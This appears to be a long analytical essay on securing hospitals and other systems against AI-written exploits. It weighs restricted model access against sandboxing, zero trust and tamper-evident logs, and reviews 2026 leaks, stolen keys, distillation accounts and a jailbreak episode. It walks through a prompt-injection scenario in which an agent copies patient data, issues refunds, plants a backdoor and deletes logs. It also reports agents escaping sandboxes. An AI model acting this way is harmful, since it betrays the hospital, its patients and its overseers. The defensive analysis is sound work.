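The most common reply to the sceptics is that a safeguard on a model can be worth having even if some people can get past it, just as a lock that can be picked still reduces burglary. Most burglars are not expert lock-pickers, and those who are have limited time and don't want to be seen. Joseph Bramah's lock was useful even though Hobbs eventually opened it.

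The comparison with house locks is a good answer to anyone who calls restriction useless because somebody will get round it. But a house lock protects one house, while a restriction on a model is more like a lock on the only shop that sells crowbars. Suppose 1,000 houses each have a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, so that about ten are broken into. Now suppose instead that the houses have no locks, and that the shop's lock fails in one year out of a hundred, after which burglars enter every house. The average is still ten break-ins a year, but all 1,000 happen together, which is much harder to plan for.

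Each approved organisation is also a possible source of a leak. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of its account in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Giving the tool to more defenders, as Schneier and many others want, therefore makes a leak more likely, which strengthens the case for not relying on the list of approved users alone.

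A developer that restricts access to a model can close a stolen account, but the thief keeps any exploits the model has already written. Attackers may also be able to get similar capabilities from other developers. Meanwhile, the restrictions can block defenders, who sometimes need the same capabilities to fix their own systems.

The reply that locks are useful does not answer the weak conclusion, which accepts this but holds that defenders should also prepare for restrictions to fail. A shopkeeper can agree that the lock on the door deters burglars and still take the day's cash to the bank. Schneier's example of layered defence is the walls of Constantinople. The city did not rely on its flooded ditch, up to 20 metres wide, to stop every attacker, because those who crossed it still faced a breastwork, an outer wall and a main wall 12 metres high.

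Anthropic and OpenAI barely dispute that restricted access is not security, since they promise only to slow attackers and give defenders a head start. The remaining disagreement is about what protects a hospital while it replaces or isolates old equipment. That work can take years, and until it is done the hospital benefits if fewer amateurs can write exploits. According to TechNode Global, after Hobbs opened the London locks, the embarrassed industry improved its products, but only after a disorienting transition. Restricting access is an attempt to make such a transition less dangerous, but it fails if the hospital treats the restriction as a reason to delay replacing or isolating its equipment.

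### Who gets to decide

Another objection, which would hold even if nobody ever stole an account, is that a few companies and the US government currently choose who receives the model. Schneier and Lie object that Anthropic decides which critical systems get defended first, although people with no say in the decision will be harmed if it overlooks something. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus praised the company's restraint but concluded that without government oversight the public is "entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs".

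The Stimson Center gives an example of a company using its control over access without users knowing. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, it told users when it had passed a risky request to an older, weaker model, but not if it suspected distillation. AI researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too, though nobody outside the company could have required it to do so.

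RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do about it. Anthropic partly addresses the criteria by listing the evidence it requires. But it can also withdraw access at its sole discretion, which leaves a rejected customer with little recourse.

The US government's criteria are less transparent. Under the June executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government new models before any other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which lets officials examine models under published legal powers. RUSI also doubts that a company negotiating alone can easily refuse a voluntary request. The US government had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of the company's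 models.

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the government's motives could widen. An intelligence agency that keeps undisclosed flaws for its own use would want to know which of them a new model is about to reveal, so that it can exploit them before anyone fixes them. In *Cut Off*, Leicht also expects an American administration to use access to leading models as leverage in unrelated negotiations sooner or later. This is a forecast, but the June order showed that the government could cut off foreign users overnight.

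Shevlane responded to the worry about corporate power by saying that governments can set the rules. That is less reassuring after a government order took the model away from approved defenders. But opening the model to everyone would not remove the problem either. Leicht points out that running a leading model takes scarce computing power, so a company with too few chips has to choose among customers anyway, and without vetting it might choose those who pay most. RUSI proposes publishing shared criteria that every developer and government would follow. This addresses the objection more directly, because it changes who makes the rules for access and lets outsiders challenge them, while still allowing restrictions.

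The concentration of power also creates a practical weakness for defenders. Fort warns against putting "a critical defensive capability behind a single API", meaning one provider's connection to its model. AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* adds that customers may have to send the provider sensitive code and details of their defences, which it can store and review. The provider needs some of that information to catch misuse, so monitoring to protect the public requires defenders to expose it. A hospital using such a service should keep a second model it can run itself, even a weaker one. AISLE already combines proprietary models with open ones it has trained further, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

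Leicht's first remedy is to make likely targets harder to damage. Mythos Preview alarmed companies because the flaws it could find might be in their own systems. A government has less reason to restrict a model if the country's hospitals and power stations can withstand attacks made with it.

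## The case for isolation and auditable controls

Leicht recommends making likely targets harder to damage, which security engineers have been doing for more than fifty years. They usually assume that an attacker can already use the system, and they limit what that attacker could do there. Supporters of this approach want security to come from isolation and from controls whose records an outsider can check. In their view, a hospital's safety should not depend on who has a model that can write exploits. If an intruder who breaks into one of the hospital's computers cannot get any further, it matters much less whether they used Mythos 5, a downloaded model or no model at all.

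### From vetting users to checking every action

In the early 1970s the US Air Force protected most of its computers by requiring every user to have clearance for the most secret file on the machine and using physical barriers to keep everyone else out. Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that this removed the threat from insiders only "by definition". The Air Force assumed that cleared people were harmless, so it did not defend the machines against them.

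To save money, the Air Force wanted people with different clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. Many of them also had to write their own programs, and they could use these to attack the operating system, which kept users' files apart. Anderson's panel knew of several major flaws in the Honeywell 6000 series that would let a user's program get past the security controls. The panel still wanted to limit who could use a system, but Anderson wrote that such a limit is not sufficient by itself, "however necessary it may be".

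Vetting does little against a hostile person who has already passed it. This is true of both Anthropic's checks and the Air Force's, although Anthropic vets the users of a tool and the Air Force vetted the users of the system it was protecting.

The panel did not think testing could make the existing operating systems safe. Each had around 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code ran with unlimited privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could expose every file. Nobody could test every route through so much code, since even a small program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^30, or over a billion.

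The panel proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that stands between programs and everything they might use. Suppose a nurse's program tries to change a patient's chart. The reference monitor looks up the nurse's permissions, finds that the nurse may read the chart but not change it, and refuses. It makes the same check when the operating system acts on the nurse's behalf. Anderson set three conditions for it:

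- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked, because a check that some programs can skip does nothing to stop those programs.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

If the reference monitor meets these conditions, flaws elsewhere in the software matter much less. An attacker who takes over the nurse's program with a new exploit can still do only what the nurse could do, however good the attacker's AI model is. But the attacker can do all of that, because the reference monitor checks permissions and cannot detect malicious intent.

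A safety classifier on a hosted model is somewhat like a reference monitor, because users can't alter it and the developer can run it on every request. But the classifier is itself an AI model, far too complicated to test exhaustively. It also has to judge what a request means, while a reference monitor only looks up a permission. Attackers can disguise that meaning, and jailbreaks exploit the classifier's need to interpret it.

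### Four principles from 1975

Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. Four of these principles are especially relevant to AI.

Open design applies Kerckhoffs's rule to computers by keeping the keys secret but not the mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder add that a sceptical customer can then check the mechanism before relying on it. Similarly, a hospital buying an AI agent can read a list of the systems the agent may reach, but it has no comparable way to check a promise that the agent will behave.

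Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. A mistake or break-in then does less damage, and investigators have fewer programs to examine.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission might have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, gives a modern example in which a company grants a customer-support agent broad access when the agent starts up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and can move on to the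 agents that handle billing and refunds.

With fail-safe defaults, a system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a list of permitted actions leaves out something a nurse needs, the nurse complains and somebody adds it, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Safeguards on general AI models mostly rely on lists of forbidden actions, because the model answers unless it or a classifier finds a reason to refuse. By contrast, a gateway that permits an agent to use five tools will refuse a sixth, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

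*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for advocates of isolation because Anderson's conditions require a mechanism that is simple and checks everything. Engineers seem to have accepted that permissions should be narrow but seldom built the small, unavoidable checkpoint that would enforce them.

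### Isolating the systems under attack

A hospital can isolate its own systems to limit what any intruder can do. It can also isolate an AI agent it runs, in case the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.

The main guidance for an organisation's own systems is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2020. Older networks relied on a perimeter firewall to inspect traffic from the internet, and anyone inside could reach much of the network. An intruder who got past the firewall could move from one machine to the next, which specialists call lateral movement. A zero-trust design assumes that an intruder is already inside, so a computer gets no privileges just for being on the organisation's network.

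A doctor's request for a patient's record goes from the laptop to a policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the records. A separate program, the policy engine, decides whether to allow the request. It can base the decision on who is asking, whether the laptop has its security updates, and whether the request fits the doctor's usual behaviour. It logs its decision, and a third component opens or closes the connection. Permission to read the records does not carry over to the pharmacy system. The arrangement is a bit like a reference monitor spread across a network.

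NIST uses the example of an airport, where passengers go through one security check and then mix freely in the departure area. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the area behind each checkpoint should be as small as possible. Network segmentation does this by dividing a network into parts with gateways between them. If a hospital has 2,000 devices on one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to attack the other 1,999. If the hospital divides them into 100 segments of 20, the intruder can try to attack only the other 19 devices in the same segment, plus any that the gateways allow it to reach. An infusion pump might be able to reach only the server that sends its drug settings.

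Even with segmentation, someone who steals a human resources employee's login and laptop can open the employee database. Zero trust is meant to stop that person from going on to the pharmacy systems.

The hospital's software suppliers can also reduce the number of flaws a model could find. Many exploits make a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent ordinary code from doing this. With formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of what a program should do and prove that the program matches it. Unlike testing, a proof covers every route through the code. But it checks the program only against what the engineers thought to describe, so a proof that a refund program never crashes does not show that it never pays twice. Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work, so they suit small, critical parts best. Anderson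 wanted the reference monitor to be small partly so that someone could prove it correct.

### Isolating the agent

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to read files, run commands or send messages. This makes it useful for repairing software, but also worth hijacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may follow them. Security specialists call an agent that does so a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions has tricked into acting for them. NIST warned in 2020 that attackers might trick software agents in this way.

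The attacker may not need to hide the instruction. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent write to any file on its computers so that the agent can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Telling the agent never to delete logs is a weak defence, since a later message might persuade it otherwise. Silverlock wrote in *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the network company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary". The security company Forescout drew a similar lesson after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of their test environments and into real systems. Cloudflare and Forescout both sell security products, but the point follows from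 Anderson's conditions, because an instruction in a prompt is not tamper-proof and does not check the agent's actions.

A more reliable boundary starts with a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and tools the agent needs. A gateway outside the model refuses any tool call that is not on a list of allowed calls.

The gateway should also limit outgoing traffic, because a hijacked agent that has read private data still needs a way to send it out. In Silverlock's design, when an agent asks for protected data, the system closes certain outgoing connections before releasing the data. The agent can't regain those connections during the same task, even if a person approves.

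Credentials should be short-lived, so a stolen one soon stops working. Anthropic's customers have to change their keys weekly, but an agent's credential can expire when its task ends. Silverlock also ties the credential to a second key that the model never receives, so a stolen copy is useless by itself.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system, before an agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Saltzer and Schroeder had a similar principle, separation of privilege, which they illustrated with a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

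Approval works only if the person reads the requests. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer spends an hour and 40 minutes a day on requests that are nearly all harmless. Silverlock compares this to a Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. A better approach is to let the agent act freely inside a narrow boundary and ask a person to approve only the few steps that could do lasting harm.

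Much of this has no agreed standard yet. In a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

### What makes a log auditable

Isolation limits damage, and a log helps people find out what happened and whether the isolation worked. Most computers keep some kind of log, but an outsider can rely on one only if it is complete, shows any tampering, is stored outside the operator's control, and is read by someone with the authority to act on it.

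The best way to make a log complete is to have the gateway write it, since every permitted action has to pass through the gateway. The agent's own account is poor evidence, because injected text that changes what an agent does can also change what it reports. Silverlock would have the gateway record whether each action read, created, changed or deleted data, and for whom. He admits the log will have gaps, because a gateway often can't read encrypted traffic and can't record anything that bypasses it. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either, because agents produce huge, repetitive logs in which the important entries can be hard to find.

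The theft of computer files can be hard to detect. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get into the cabinet but will damage it, so the owner will know. Stealing computer files usually leaves no such damage, and a clever intruder can erase the record of the theft.

A hash chain makes the damage visible again. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which almost always changes if the text changes. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

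fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Suppose an agent copied 950 patient records and an intruder later changes that number in the log to 0.

| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
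|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened 14 files | 31 × 0 + 14 = 14, so 014 | Opened 14 files | 014 |
| 2 | Copied 950 records | 31 × 14 + 950 = 1,384, so 384 | Copied 0 records | 31 × 14 + 0 = 434, so 434 |
| 3 | Changed 2 files | 31 × 384 + 2 = 11,906, so 906 | Changed 2 files | 31 × 434 + 2 = 13,456, so 456 |

The intruder did not touch the third entry, but its fingerprint is now 456. An auditor who wrote down 906 will know that someone has altered the log. The intruder can easily defeat this toy function by changing the third entry to "Changed 452 files", which brings the fingerprint back to 906. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints, or about 10^77. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second log that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint.

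An intruder who controls the whole chain can alter an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint, and produce a false log that is consistent. To expose the change, somebody else has to hold a recent fingerprint. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that requests to delete logs wait for a person's approval. This protects the log from the agent but not from the hospital's administrators. To guard against them, the hospital could send the latest fingerprint to its insurer or regulator every few minutes. The fingerprint does not reveal the entries, so no patient data has to leave the hospital. The log still needs strict protection, since it can help an attacker choose which systems and accounts to target.

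A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the computer wrote it. The guidance describes a purchasing agent with access to a company's email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and has the agent approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent did approve them.

Finally, someone has to read the log and have the authority to act on it. If a security officer finds on Monday that an agent is copying patient records but can't suspend it until a committee meets on Friday, the agent can keep copying them until then. Anthropic and OpenAI do well on this point because they monitor their customers and can close an account quickly. But the people who read those logs mostly work for the companies themselves. For their access programmes to count as auditable controls, an outsider would need to be able to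 check, for example, how often misuse got past the monitoring.

### One repair with two designs

Suppose a hospital's payment system pays a refund twice if someone sends the same request twice within a second. The hospital asks an agent to fix the bug. The bug report includes a complaint from a supposed patient, where an attacker has hidden instructions to copy all payment records to an outside address, send refunds to a certain account, and delete the logs. In the worst case, the agent obeys.

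In the first design, the hospital is in a hurry and lets the agent use an administrator's account with a key that never expires. The agent reads the live database, which holds the names, bills and bank details of 300,000 patients, and sends the data to the attacker over the internet. It finds the credential that connects the hospital to its bank and issues the refunds. It repairs the original flaw, as the hospital asked, but adds a hidden way back into the payment software. It deletes the logs and sends the attacker the administrator's key, which still works after the agent has finished. If the account also opens the pharmacy system, the attacker can get into that too. The hospital sees a successful repair and may first learn about the rest from its bank.

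In the second design, the agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the refund code and 50 invented refund records. It can edit the copy, run tests and submit one proposed change. Its credential expires after 30 minutes. An engineer reviews the change, and a separate system that the agent can't control installs it and keeps the old version in case the change causes problems.

The agent reads the same complaint and tries to obey. It can't reach the live database, so it can copy only the 50 invented records, and it has no internet connection to send them over. It has no bank credential and can't write to the logs. The gateway records each refused attempt, which should alert the engineer, because an agent fixing a refund bug has no reason to look for patients' bank details.

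| What the attacker wants | Agent with broad access | Isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient payment records | All 300,000 | None, only 50 invented records |
| Money | Refunds through the hospital's bank connection | None directly |
| A way back in | Hidden code, installed immediately | Hidden code, if the reviewer misses it |
| A lasting credential | Administrator's key with no expiry | Credential that expires in 30 minutes and that the agent can't send out |
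| Deleted evidence | Yes | No |

The attacker's best remaining chance is to hide something in the proposed change. The agent could write a repair that stops double refunds for every account except one, and the engineer might overlook the exception. The hospital can make this harder by running tests that the agent did not write and by allowing changes only to the refund code, since a strange line is easier to spot among 40 lines than among 4,000.

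The hospital can also plan for the engineer to miss the bad change. A small separate program could sit between the payment system and the bank and block any refund that would take the total refunded above what the patient paid. An attacker who paid a $200 bill could then get back at most $200, even if the bad change went live. This program would be a reference monitor for refunds, simple enough to test thoroughly. It would also have limited the damage from the original flaw before anyone found it.

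The sandbox is software too, and a capable agent might break out of it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The hospital should therefore run the sandbox on a machine that holds no useful credentials and has no route to the live system. Even with these precautions, payment software is a sensitive place to start with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The first design clearly goes against that advice. In the second, the agent never touches anything sensitive, although its work may end up in a sensitive system.

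### Costs and limits

The hospital has to buy gateways, prepare test data and pay engineers to review changes, but it doesn't have to invent the technology. NIST (2025) worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero-trust systems from commercially available products, and published the details so that others could copy them. The hospital could also proceed gradually, isolating its payment system this year and its laboratory next year. NIST expected in 2020 that most organisations would run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences while they modernised.

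Restricted access still has an advantage in cost. When Anthropic limits who can use a model, every hospital gets some protection, including those that have done nothing. Isolation protects only the hospitals that build it, and a small hospital may have nobody able to do so. Suppliers could help by selling equipment that is isolated by default.

Anderson recognised the problem of old systems from the start. He expected a study of the Air Force's existing operating systems to show that rebuilding them was neither economically nor technically feasible. In the meantime, the panel saw few alternatives to running them as closed systems whose users all had the same clearance, though it recommended some interim work, such as systems that would let people query a database without writing programs. So the panel, whose report introduced the reference monitor, accepted that vetting users would have to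 continue until something better was ready. Supporters of Project Glasswing could reasonably make the same argument about hospitals today.

A hospital that can't rebuild a machine can at least put a gateway in front of it. The gateway might let an old scanner send images to one server and communicate with nothing else. The scanner's flaws remain, but an attacker has to take over that server to reach them. Schneier recommends this restrictive layer for equipment that nobody can patch.

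Isolation can also make systems less useful. NIST accepts that disconnecting a resource from the network and allowing access only through a connected terminal would be too restrictive in most cases. An isolated agent may also lack information it needs. If the double refunds happen only when the bank is slow to reply, an agent with 50 invented records and no bank connection might never reproduce the problem, and an engineer would have to add recordings of the bank's replies to the sandbox.

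One approach is to start with narrow permissions and widen them when they block useful work. Silverlock would have a person review each wider permission and apply it only to later tasks, because an attacker could otherwise repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. He has no complete solution for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them in its answer to Bob. Giving the agent only the permissions that both people share avoids the leak but makes it less useful to Alice.

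The most important limit is that isolating one's own agent doesn't constrain an attacker's agent. Criminals won't sandbox their agents or send the logs to a regulator. The hospital has to rely instead on the isolation around its systems, which applies to any intruder. In the payment example, the program that caps refunds would limit an outsider's agent as well as the hospital's own. But the payment page has to accept requests from the internet, so an attacker with a strong model can keep probing it. Isolation limits what the attacker gains from breaking in, but it may not prevent the break-in. Restricting access to strong models can help prevent break-ins if it leaves fewer attackers with such a model.

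A strong model can also look for flaws in the gateways. NIST warns that an attacker who controls the component that opens connections could reach resources the policy would otherwise protect, and that a failure in the policy system could stop a whole organisation from working. This is why Anderson wanted the enforcing mechanism to be small enough to verify. A cap on refunds can meet that condition, but a commercial zero-trust product that weighs identity, device health and past behaviour for thousands of users is much harder to verify. The security of a hospital that depends on such a product therefore still rests partly on defenders finding the product's flaws before attackers do.

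## Do the restrictions keep attackers out?

Whether defenders find such flaws first depends partly on who can use the strongest models. Sceptics say that capable attackers can get past the restrictions with a stolen login, a false account or a jailbreak. By late 2026 people had done all three, but what they gained varied a lot. Someone who steals a key to an ordinary chatbot, for example, has broken the rules but still can't use Mythos. How much each case matters depends on which model the intruders reached and how much it would do for them.

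### A contractor's login

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and a small group of outsiders began using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, relying on one person familiar with the matter and on documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group met in a private online forum and got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

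The group still had to find the model, and it did so using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the leaked material was about Anthropic's past practices, and the group used it to guess the model's location. Part of the model's protection was therefore security through obscurity, since it relied on outsiders not guessing the address.

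The group does not seem to have attacked anything. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group did harmless things, such as building simple test websites, and stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid detection. If so, Anthropic's monitoring limited what the group asked the model to do, even though it didn't keep the group out. A criminal who wanted one good exploit and didn't mind losing the account afterwards would have less reason to be careful.

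Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It is unclear whether the company had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg's report, but nobody had shut them out by then, since they could still give a live demonstration.

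The account rules that Anthropic now applies to approved customers would probably not have stopped this. Multi-factor authentication and weekly key changes work well against a stranger who has stolen a password, but an employee who shares a login can also share the second factor and next week's key. Accepting requests only from approved networks might not help either, if the group worked from inside the vendor's environment. Background checks and controls on staff devices address misuse by insiders more directly. Anthropic requires both for customers in its upper tiers, but this leak came from a supplier, so a developer needs to hold its suppliers to the same rules.

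Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". He has a point, since one person's login and a good guess were apparently enough to get in. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

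The number of companies then grew quickly and was about 200 in June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 percent, compared with 63 percent for 100 companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. He offered no direct evidence, but an intelligence service has more ways to recruit or pressure a contractor than an online forum does.

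### Stolen keys

People were selling hijacked access to AI models well before Mythos. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected exposed customer login details from public sources, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. The content buyers made included fake intimate images of celebrities.

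In this group, some people built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the end users only had to follow instructions. That division of work is relevant to hacking hospitals, even though the images have little to do with it. A restriction stops keeping amateurs out once a professional sells them a way around it.

By 2026 criminals were using hijacked AI models to run attacks. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, an attacker's software connected to it and sent its full instructions. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the instructions were to scan the internet for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The software gave the model about 74 tools and let it take up to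 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner would have paid for the computing power.

The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Those figures measure how many people and programs were looking for models to hijack, not how many succeeded. Most requests were scans, attempts with stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files. The targets Symantec lists are also mostly careless installations, such as model servers left open to the internet and hastily built test systems. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether attackers can get access to Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber.

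But the list also includes gateways, which should worry approved customers. Many companies put a gateway in front of their paid AI accounts so that staff can share them. If a hospital with approved access to Anthropic's defensive tier left its gateway open, an intruder could use that access without stealing a key. Changing the key every week would not help, because the gateway would always have the current one.

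Symantec's researchers said that attackers use other people's accounts to save money, stay anonymous and avoid bans. Bans are therefore enough of a nuisance that criminals work around them. The operators also sent the decoy a jailbreak with their instructions, since a commercial model can still refuse requests from a stolen account.

### False customers

A company can use fraudulent accounts to collect the answers it needs to copy a model through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell access.

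The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern across the accounts revealed them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network could replace it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

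These accounts got past the checks on an ordinary commercial service, which are much weaker than those for the restricted tiers. An attacker is unlikely to be able to fake 24,000 security firms, each with a year in business and client references. Mass false accounts are therefore mainly a threat to models on general sale, such as Fable 5. A copier who collects Fable 5's answers should get few exploits, because the safeguards block them, but can still collect examples of the coding and reasoning skills that a model needs to write exploits.

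### Eighteen days in June

The best-known jailbreak of a restricted capability involved no criminals. Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed almost at once to have jailbroken it, and that Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak. A report by researchers at Amazon, a member of Project Glasswing, had far greater consequences. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon warned the government.

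On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched both models off for everyone late that evening.

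The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt every new release.

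Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard but reached only its safety margin, not the abilities it was there to protect.

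Anthropic ran those comparisons while two of its products were switched off, so it had a strong interest in the result. But a coalition of security experts made the same argument, and the list of models is specific enough for others to check. The episode is therefore poor evidence that attackers could get Mythos-level help from Fable 5, but better evidence that outsiders can quickly find gaps in a new set of classifiers, which they did within three days of the public release.

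The government restored access to the version with fewer safeguards first. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, the public version with strong safeguards. Officials apparently trusted the vetting of Mythos 5 users more than Fable 5's classifiers. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

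By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block methods that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic expects people to find more such methods. It has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

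### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with other tools | The output speeds up even expert hackers |
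| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has been used to find a previously unknown flaw in very widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably be level 0, going by Anthropic's account of the report.

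Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that finds it scores zero, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to recall a product, because a recall does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It is less useful to a hospital trying to judge its own danger. Suppose downloadable models improve until anyone can use them to find a certain kind of flaw. A jailbreak that gets a model to find such flaws then drops to level 0, even though the hospital now faces more capable attackers.

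Anthropic also had some interest in proposing this scale, since the government had just recalled its product and the scale makes the recall look like an overreaction. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. It could be more credible if an independent body did the scoring, because the result depends heavily on which other tools the scorer compares the model with.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

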